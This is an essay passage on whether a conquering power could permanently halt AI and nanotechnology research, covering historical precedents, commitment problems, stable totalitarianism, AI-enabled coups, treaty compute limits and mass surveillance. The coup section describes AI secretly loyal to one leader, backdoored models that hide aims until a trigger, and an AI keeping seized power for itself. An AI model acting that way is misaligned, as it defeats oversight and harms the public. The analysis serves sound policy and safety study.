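The Soviet Union promised to give up germ weapons and then expanded its programme to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans their development and stockpiling. The Soviet government was one of the treaty's three depositaries, which keep its official documents. Around the time the treaty came into force, the Soviet government was building up the largest secret germ-weapons programme ever discovered, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat.

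Fear of a hidden rival helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991.

Nixon's decision is more encouraging evidence that a great power might restrain itself. He gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union was still a dangerous enemy and before there was a treaty banning them. But the United States sacrificed fairly little. It already had nuclear weapons, it kept its defensive research, and biological weapons might have helped poorer countries more than they helped the Americans. A conqueror would find it much harder to give up AI, which would be useful for nearly everything it did.

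The world learned about the Soviet programme largely from scientists who left. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. After a worldwide conquest, a scientist who wanted to expose a secret laboratory would have no foreign government to tell.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is the best example of a conquering regime that let a military technology stagnate. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese craftsmen soon made them in large numbers. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle in 1600, and his forces destroyed the last serious opposition in 1615. His family then ruled for about 250 years.

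The American writer Noel Perrin popularized the story of Japan's turn away from guns in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Perrin, the shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in one place, required a licence for every order, and approved few orders except their own, until Japan had largely gone back to the sword. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that people can give up a technology they already have.

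Historians have found many more guns than Perrin's account suggests. Conrad Totman, who reviewed the book, was an early critic. The shogunate and the regional lords kept arsenals, and samurai went on studying gunnery. David Howell has described how common guns were in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive off boar and deer. The government tried to control who had guns and how they used them, but it did not give guns up.

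It is still true that Japan made little progress in firearms for two centuries, while European armies replaced the matchlock with better weapons. The regime had won, faced no serious foreign threat and had little use for improved guns. An optimist about premise 4 would predict this outcome.

Japan's restraint ended when a rival appeared. The shogunate had forbidden the lords to build large ships in 1635. It lifted the ban in 1853, within months of an American squadron arriving to demand that Japan open its ports, and the country began buying and copying modern weapons. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals, so its restraint might last longer. But it would have more reason to resume research than the shoguns did, because AI or nanotechnology might cure diseases and help it find people developing the technology in secret. Better muskets offered the shoguns neither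 benefit, so they gave up very little by neglecting them.

### Whether a dominant state can bind itself

A conqueror might want to promise in advance that it would close its own laboratories, because other countries might then resist it less. Patell and Guest study a related promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so.

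One obstacle is the "power-shift problem". To work, a penalty must still matter to the state after it has become dominant. Forfeiting $1 trillion would hurt the United States now, but not much if AI had made its economy a hundred times larger.

The type-shift problem is that a state's aims can change. New leaders may want different things, and the same leaders may change their minds as domination comes within reach. According to Patell and Guest, a rival that would lose c by attacking now and V by being crushed later will refrain from attacking only while the chance of such a change is no more than c/V. With c at 20 and V at 200, the limit is 10 percent. If every change of government had a 3 percent chance of bringing in leaders who would break the promise, the cumulative chance would exceed that limit after four changes.

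Patell and Guest compare four costs a state could take on to make its promise believable:

| Cost | Example | Would it restrain a state that planned to cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Only if breaking it cost more than cheating gained |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now to show good faith | No, the money has gone either way |
| Instalment cost | A payment due every year, whatever happens | No, for the same reason |
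| Reducible cost | A deposit returned if the state keeps its word | Only if the deposit was worth more than cheating |

A government can't prove its restraint just by spending a lot of money. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war by a rival would cost either of them 30. If the rival will attack unless it sees an expensive gesture, the aggressive government should be willing to pay up to 130, because the gesture lets it avoid the war and gain domination. The restrained government should pay only up to 30, since it gains only by avoiding the war. Any gesture expensive enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore already be too expensive for the restrained one.

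The deposit is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the Americans broke their word. If the United States were strong enough, it might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

They also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which remove an option. For example, a country might build only AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help it attack others. Developers cannot yet train AI to refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. Rivals would also have to be sure there were no secret systems. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

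Much of this also applies to a promise to stop research, and most of it makes the promise harder to trust. A deposit needs a holder whom the state cannot overpower, and a reputation needs an audience that can punish a liar. Neither would exist after a worldwide conquest. Research is also easier to hide than an attack, so a penalty for breaking the promise might never be applied. A forbidden laboratory could be hidden inside a secret military programme. Patell and Guest point out that the Pentagon can already limit reports on its most secret programmes to a few members of Congress and their staff.

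The type-shift problem is worse for a permanent halt, because a single government can restart the work for all its successors. If each new government has a 3 percent chance of abandoning the halt, the chance that at least one of twenty successive governments would do so is about 46 percent. Drexler hoped that open institutions with "great built-in inertia regarding their objectives" would protect his plan for active shields from this kind of drift. A conqueror could try the same, for instance by writing the halt into its constitution, but it would still control the courts and the army that enforced the constitution.

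Partly reassuring a rival may prevent a war, but it is not enough for a halt to dangerous research, because any laboratory that keeps running can cause an accident.

Foreclosure is the one method that may work better for research. A sincere conqueror would only have to constrain its successors, without having to prove its own good intentions. It could demolish its advanced chip factories and the factories that supply their machines. Rebuilding them would take years and be hard to hide. It would have to do this soon after victory, before its officials got used to being the only people with the technology, and it would have to police the world with the chips it had left. A government that refused to give up those chips would face the exemption problem again.

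### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic offered a small example of a leader slowing itself down. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei was prepared to extend it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

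*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the technology is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research during the pause.

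Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept this policy while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

Outsiders could not easily tell how much the company had given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. In September, Karpf (2026) had argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry could not be relied on to restrain itself, noting that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay selling shares to the public. The same month, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

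The delay is weak evidence about whether a conqueror would stop its own research, and it is unclear which answer it supports. Anthropic slowed down with competitors close behind, so a state with no competitors might find slowing down easier. But a company has customers, employees who can leave, and a government that can punish it, while a state that ruled the world would have much less to fear from anyone. Anthropic also delayed to prepare for its next model, whereas a conqueror would have to give up building one.

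Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits will be great, and he believes people can build it safely. Conquest would remove only the first reason, so a conquering power that shared his views might still continue its own research.

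## The danger of a state with no outside check

A conqueror that closed its own laboratories would still rule people who could not vote it out or get help from abroad. Drexler's six premises don't cover this danger, because a government could fully maintain the halt and still treat its subjects terribly.

### How other countries limit a tyrant

Foreign armies ended some of the worst governments of the twentieth century. The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany, and in January 1979 Vietnam drove out Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed about a quarter of the population in less than four years. Even when no invasion comes, the threat of one forces a tyrant to keep some competent generals and productive factories.

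Other countries also give people somewhere to flee, and under a world state there would be none. Rome's emperors ruled so much territory that their victims had no refuge. Edward Gibbon wrote in *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in.

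A freer country nearby can also change the minds of a tyrant's own officials. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this was probably the main reason totalitarian governments often softened when their leaders changed. He argues this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

### Why Caplan thinks a world tyranny could last

Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian governments fell because of a built-in weakness or bad luck. Hitler lost a war he did not have to start. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure while millions starved. Conditions were comparatively good by the time reform began, so misrule alone did not bring the system down. It changed when new leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union and Deng Xiaoping in China, no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for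 it.

Top officials had lost faith partly because they travelled abroad more than ordinary people did and saw richer, happier countries. A regime could keep its future leaders from losing faith by cutting itself off, like North Korea. But it would then stop learning from foreigners, and might eventually fall so far behind that they could overthrow it at little risk.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. With no rival to fall behind and no freer country for its citizens to envy, it could let science and the economy stagnate without endangering its power. This is especially worrying in the case of a worldwide halt, because a government whose official purpose was to prevent dangerous research could call stagnation a success.

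Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more:

| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

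He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and there is little evidence for them. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. The estimates are at least consistent with each other. If the overall chance is 5 percent and the chance under a single government is 25 percent, he must think a single government is no more than 20 percent likely. But the 250-fold gap between his estimates for a single government and for many countries only expresses his argument in numbers and isn't separate evidence for it.

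Caplan also expected any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subjugate the others, but Caplan thought modern communications would stop any country from keeping a monopoly long enough to do so. So his 25 percent estimate does not cover a world government that begins with an invasion. The chance of tyranny after a conquest could well be higher, because the conqueror would start with garrisons, informers and billions of subjects who had never voted for it.

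A world state might break up, which is a good reason to doubt Caplan. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, no foreign power was close to conquering his empire, but two of his brothers fought over the succession and the empire split into four. If a world state split, its pieces could become the rivals it had lacked.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also describes lasting totalitarianism as hard to achieve, because a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. These obstacles would hinder most tyrants, but a power that had conquered everyone else to enforce a halt would already dominate the world and have no outside competitors.

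### Ruling without soldiers or workers

With no foreign governments left, the main check on rulers would be their need for other people to carry out their orders. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop their government from giving up Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, partly because conscripts refused to follow the generals.

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worried about what rulers would do once they no longer needed conscripts or other human labour. States have always depended on that labour, he wrote, and even genocide has been "expensive and troublesome to organize and execute". With assemblers to make things and AI to replace engineers, administrators and even leaders, a state could "simply discard people". He thought a democracy might use this freedom well, since it would no longer need people as taxpayers or bureaucrats, but a state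 that existed to exploit people might kill them. He took some consolation in thinking that a government able to enslave people biologically would probably not bother.

This worry applies in a milder form even to governments that aren't murderous. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, because such people work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue, that reason would largely disappear. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring the results.

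A conqueror that really gave up superintelligence and assemblers would still need millions of soldiers, police and workers, which would make its rule easier to overthrow. If it secretly kept the technology, it could do without most of these people, so the research that made an accident possible would also make the regime harder to remove.

### How a few people could take over the enforcement agency

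The conquering country might start with good leaders who then lose control to a faction. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a government. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, well beyond the AI that existed at the time.

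One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. Such AI could be built even if nobody is plotting to seize power. A president has a legal claim to command the army, and engineers may struggle to specify when an autonomous weapon should refuse an order, or may not have time to try in a crisis. The head of an agency enforcing a halt could argue that a drone raiding an illegal laboratory must follow orders without first checking whether they are constitutional. That might be right for the raid, but the same drone would also obey an order to surround parliament.

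AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company could replace the staff with obedient AI systems and tell them to build a hidden loyalty to their boss into every later model. Those models might eventually design the army's robots. Researchers have trained simple models that hide their aims until a chosen signal appears, though such deception was still easy to discover in 2025. Finding a sophisticated version might require auditors with AI about as good as the AI they were checking, and after a worldwide ban, perhaps nobody outside the enforcement agency would have AI that good.

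The third danger in the Forethought analysis is exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this to come from rising costs, one project pulling ahead, or a government merging its country's projects. A conqueror that banned everyone else's AI and kept some to enforce the ban would give itself that exclusive access by law.

People with that monopoly could seize power by hacking the army's robots, many of which might share the same flaws if one AI project had designed them all. They would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. They could also build a secret robot army in automated factories, with no workers to expose it. Under a halt, the inspectors looking for hidden factories would work for the same agency that owned the secret ones.

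A takeover could also happen gradually. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but some elected leaders have instead removed the limits on their power one at a time. AI would let an official use existing laws against opponents on a much larger scale. A ban on AI research would be particularly easy to misuse, because evidence of a hidden model would often be secret and almost any office has a computer.

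Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, let outsiders audit it, share the strongest capabilities among many institutions, and ensure that nobody commands enough robots for a coup. These precautions are sensible in a world with several AI developers, but many of them conflict with a strict halt, which would leave as few organisations as possible with powerful AI. Each extra supplier could restart the forbidden research.

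Suppliers could also write limits into their contracts, but a powerful customer may refuse them. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. An appeals court sided with the Pentagon, though a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic could sue, and it had other customers. A company whose only legal customer was the world's government would be in a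 weaker position.

The coup scenarios are still speculative. Mature democracies very rarely have military coups, because soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution. A conqueror that froze AI at a modest level would also avoid many of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

An attempt at such a coup could also endanger the halt. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, with few people to keep it under control. An AI with other aims could keep the power for itself.

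### Whether the victors would give power back

Supporters of conquest can answer that a democracy might win the war, keep its own institutions and eventually return power to the people it had defeated. The United States and its allies did roughly this after the Second World War. Japan regained its independence in April 1952, and West Germany became almost fully sovereign in May 1955.

West Germany and Japan recovered their independence while the Soviet Union was threatening them. As Edelstein notes, the Americans at first wanted to limit German and Japanese industry, but changed their minds once the Cold War began. The Americans needed strong allies, and the Germans and Japanese wanted protection. West Germany joined NATO within days of becoming sovereign, and American troops stayed in Japan under a security treaty. A conqueror with no rival left would have much less to gain from strengthening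 its former enemies.

Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had a rival too and kept control of Eastern Europe. It sent tanks against protesters in East Germany in 1953 and against reforming governments in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Edelstein leaves these countries out of his list of occupations, partly because it is hard to name any date before 1989 when Soviet control ended. American democracy probably made a difference. The United States also left the Dominican Republic in 1924 and Haiti in 1934, when no great power was competing seriously for either.

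A conquering democracy might well withdraw its troops, but the defeated countries could then reopen their laboratories, so the halt might not be permanent. West Germany offers some hope, because it promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and kept that promise as a free country. But it had American nuclear weapons to protect it and allied troops on its soil.

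Ruling other countries can also damage democracy at home. French officers in Algiers backed an earlier revolt in May 1958, three years before the one that failed. Paratroopers took over Corsica, and the threat that they would land near Paris helped to end the Fourth Republic. The politicians turned to General Charles de Gaulle, who preserved democracy and eventually granted Algeria independence. France was lucky that he did, and it was trying to hold only one territory of about ten million people.

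The conqueror could instead hand its power to a world federation. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes the return of this old hope to mainstream scholarship, with some writers favouring a formal world state and others something much looser. Postwar Germany and Japan are not good precedents, because the Allies returned power to separate countries and kept their own armies.

Distributing votes would also be a problem for a federation. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If the United States conquered the world and then gave every adult an equal vote, the other 96 percent could elect a government that ended the halt. If it gave itself a veto to prevent this, the federation would be an American empire even though it had an elected parliament.

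Armies raise the same difficulty, because a member state strong enough to resist a federal tyrant would also be strong enough to protect a forbidden laboratory. If the federation disarmed its members to enforce the halt, they would have to rely on its courts and elections for protection against tyranny. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against totalitarianism better than separate countries do. It might for a while, but Caplan replied that if such a government became totalitarian, nobody outside it would be left to help.

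### Whether tyranny would be better than extinction

The strongest reply is that people can survive a bad government but not extinction. Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. Bostrom makes a related argument in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He says the reason to want global governance and comprehensive surveillance grows roughly in proportion to the likelihood of technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation.

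This reply works well for a tyranny that will end. Suppose a tyranny lasts 500 years and people then live freely for a million. The 500 years would be terrible for those who lived through them, but they would be only 0.05 percent of the future that extinction would have prevented. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would see it differently, because a tyranny that outlasts those people is permanent for them, although most people under Stalin still preferred to go on living.

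A tyranny that never ends is harder to compare with extinction. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts both as existential catastrophes because each permanently destroys humanity's potential. Caplan thinks eternal totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, a free future 100 and a permanent tyranny T, and that conquest lowers the chance of extinction by d but adds a chance t of permanent tyranny. Leaving aside the harm from the war, conquest is worthwhile only if d > t × (1 − T/100).

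Caplan's figure of 25 percent can stand in for t, though he was not estimating the effect of conquest. If life under the tyranny is half as good as a free future, conquest has to cut the chance of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it is no better than extinction, the cut has to be more than 25 points. If it is as bad as a free future is good (T = −100), the cut has to be more than 50 points, which is possible only if extinction was more than 50 percent likely without conquest.

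Nobody could know whether a tyranny would be permanent. If it had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 23,000. If the yearly chance of collapse were 0.1 percent, its chance of lasting that long would be 37 percent. Most past tyrannies fell much sooner, but they had foreign enemies and mortal leaders. Caplan thinks life extension could keep a ruler in power indefinitely, and brain scans or genetic tests could keep sceptics from becoming the next ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that rulers could use AI to pursue their goals long after a coup. So the reply is most convincing if the conqueror also gives up advanced technology.

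The people asking for this power would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Caplan observes that totalitarian movements have typically claimed the world faced an evil that only great sacrifices could remove, and that many of those evils turned out to be tolerable. This is a reason to want evidence from people who would gain nothing from the conquest, but it does not show that the danger from superintelligence is small.

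### What a treaty authority would have in common with a conqueror

A worldwide treaty could enforce a halt without removing most outside checks. Member states would keep their armies, courts and elections, and could refuse to cooperate if the treaty's enforcement authority began arresting journalists. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Under a treaty, dissidents could still flee abroad, though every member state would be obliged to stop them from doing the forbidden research.

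Conquest itself removes independent armies and foreign refuges, and it imposes rule on people who never agreed to it. Other dangers come from enforcing the halt, so a treaty authority would share them. It too would need secrecy, inspectors with the right to enter private buildings, and perhaps AI that nobody else could have. A faction could capture the authority, and its officials could accuse personal enemies of hiding chips. If a single supplier built all of the authority's AI, the secret-loyalty problem would be about as bad as under a conqueror.

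The authority might also expand its powers. Caplan imagines a world environmental agency that gradually takes over economic policy, because almost everything affects the environment, and eventually becomes a government. An AI authority could expand in the same way because almost everything uses computers. MIRI's draft treaty reduces this danger by leaving military force with member states. If members later gave the authority an army stronger than their own, they would lose much of that protection, even though nobody had conquered them.

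## Watching the whole world indefinitely

Whoever enforced a halt, with or without a conquest, would have to find forbidden research before it succeeded. Drexler's fifth premise is that even a conqueror that closed its own laboratories might not keep up "unending, omnipresent vigilance" over everyone else's. If its inspectors could enter any building, read any file and question anybody, they would not have to guess from satellite pictures what was happening inside a data centre, but they would still have to know what to look for and keep looking.

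### Rules for an AI halt

MIRI's draft treaty is a detailed attempt to specify what inspectors would look for, and a conqueror could adopt its rules unchanged. It limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer their draft to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
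|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of a model from before the halt, above 10^23 | Banned | More than ten weeks |

No one could keep more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent computing power, outside a monitored site. Before a run in the middle band, developers would hand over their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that it used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

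The rule in the last row is the weakest, because a lawful, unmonitored set of 16 chips could break it in about ten weeks.

Under the treaty, governments would have 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100 chips into declared sites. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those below 100. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and use about 24 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home. A country would have to accept at most 20 surprise inspections a year. A conqueror could carry out that many in a morning, but a great many buildings have room for two servers.

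Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. So the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited parts of this work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue. But a faster way to train a program that designs drugs may also work for a chatbot. The treaty doesn't supply the natural stopping line Drexler was looking for, but its technical body would decide such cases and could move the boundary whenever it needed to.

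The research ban is more practical than it sounds because few people work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, follow their careers and sit in their offices. The authority could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center has done for former Soviet weapons scientists since 1994. At a million dollars a year each, that would cost $5 billion a year, which is cheap compared with a war. Tracking the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or the millions who know the basics, would be harder.

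### How better methods shrink the target

The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, it would fall a hundredfold in about 6.6 years. Training a model that now takes 10^24 operations, or two years on 16 chips, would then take 10^22 operations, or one week on the same chips. Training that model would therefore drop from the limit above which runs are banned to the limit below which they are unsupervised.

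Most measured rates are faster than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found two- to sixfold improvement each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a later paper on how governments could lose control of AI, gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The estimates vary so much partly because the rate is hard to measure reliably. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match earlier ones with less computing, and warns that this method can produce absurd results. If a model matched one released a month earlier with a fifth of the computing, naively extrapolating that gain over a year would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

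| Fall in the computing needed | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time until one chip can do what 16 do now |
|---|---|---|
| Half every five years | 33 years | 20 years |
| Half every year | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| To a third every year | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| To a sixth every year | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| To a sixtieth every year | 1.1 years | 8 months |

At the threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues use, inspectors who begin by looking for pairs of servers would need to look for single chips after two and a half years. *The Closing Window* concludes that controls based on computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

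A research ban would slow all this down, though nobody has measured by how much. The first row of the table shows what success might look like. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It re-examines an earlier estimate that progress was 2.83-fold a year, and suggests that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. If this is right, much of the apparent progress came from companies using more computing every year, and a cap on training would stop that part of it. A hidden group with a few chips would also gain less from ideas that help mainly at large scale.

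But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced it. Inspectors would have to stop the next such group without knowing what it was about to discover. They might also have to watch for entirely different approaches to AI. Scher and colleagues expect these would need far less computing, so limits on chips would not contain them.

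### Models that already exist

If a halt began now, strong models would already be on private computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Nobody could recall all the copies. Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent large amounts of further training, and accept that people would keep using such models. The chip limits would still restrict this use somewhat, since a very large model needs several AI chips to run at a useful speed.

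This was a reasonable compromise in 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously able to do much AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

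Even OpenAI's own agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so these figures do not show that a group with a downloaded model could replace OpenAI's staff. But inspectors could no longer concentrate on training. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could prevent training and still let people run finished models by requiring slow cables. Slow cables would not stop somebody from using a finished model to work out a better training method.

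Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, controls would also have to cover the use of models, and would be more invasive. Inspectors could check a data centre's declaration by rerunning samples of the work it listed. They would then have to decide whether a long conversation about mathematics was a student's homework or part of a forbidden project. Keeping track of 5,000 researchers would also achieve less, because a few unknown people with a good model could do work that used to need a large team.

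A conqueror that demolished the chip factories to bind its successors could avoid much of this by destroying the existing AI chips too. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. This is probably the best answer to Drexler's fifth premise, at least for the first ten years. But it would end nearly all present uses of AI, including the conqueror's own use of it to police the ban. Ordinary computers would remain, and better methods could eventually allow people to build dangerous AI on them.

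### Less to count in nanotechnology

Nanotechnology has no equivalent of the AI chip for inspectors to control. Drexler wrote that destroying all life with replicators would take "only a single speck made of ordinary elements". Inspectors could not control such common ingredients, so they would have to control the research, much of which is ordinary biochemistry.

Drexler expected engineers to build the first crude assemblers by designing proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. In 1986 biochemists could get bacteria to make almost any protein, but could not reliably design one that would fold into the shape they wanted. Computer programs now help them design such proteins, and work on designing proteins and predicting their shapes won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Laboratories use these programs to look for new drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes.

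Suppose an inspector visits a laboratory where biochemists are designing proteins that lock together into a rigid frame. The frame could carry a vaccine, or it could hold the parts of a molecular machine. The equipment and chemicals would be the same in both cases, and biochemists who sincerely intended to make a vaccine might publish something that helped others build the machine. With full access, the inspector could learn what they were doing but not where it would lead. The authority could ban the whole field, which would do great harm to medicine, or allow it and accept that the field would keep moving towards assemblers.

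Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, argued that bans on nanotechnology and AI were as unlikely as complete bans on nuclear and biological technology had been, because all of these technologies have valuable peaceful uses. Governments had also resisted inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them, which Hughes attributes to worries about company secrets and biodefence research. The United States and Russia would not accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites either. A conqueror could ignore such objections, so Hughes's political argument has little force against conquest. But the technologies would still have peaceful uses, and these would still be hard to distinguish from dangerous ones.

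Because assemblers are a long way off, inspectors could probably ignore most biochemistry for years and look for a few milestones, such as a molecular machine that could make some of its own parts. But monitoring would become harder as the danger grew, since each new tool would put the next milestone within reach of more laboratories.

### Watching everybody

If inspectors cannot recognise dangerous work from the equipment, they could watch the people instead. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known description of how to do this. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and cooperation between states improve greatly. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be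 a black one (devastating), such as an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries.

To survive an invention like that, states would have to stop nearly everybody who tried to use it. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones covering every direction. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station. An officer there can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuses.

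Bostrom calculates that if the price of surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could watch everyone for less than 1 percent of its income. Watching today's 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces.

The staffing seems manageable too. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, it would raise about 23 million false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to check, 470,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them. East Germany's secret police had roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people, a ratio that would require about 140 million employees and informers worldwide. Drexler had already predicted that AI would let states listen to everyone "without employing half the population as listeners".

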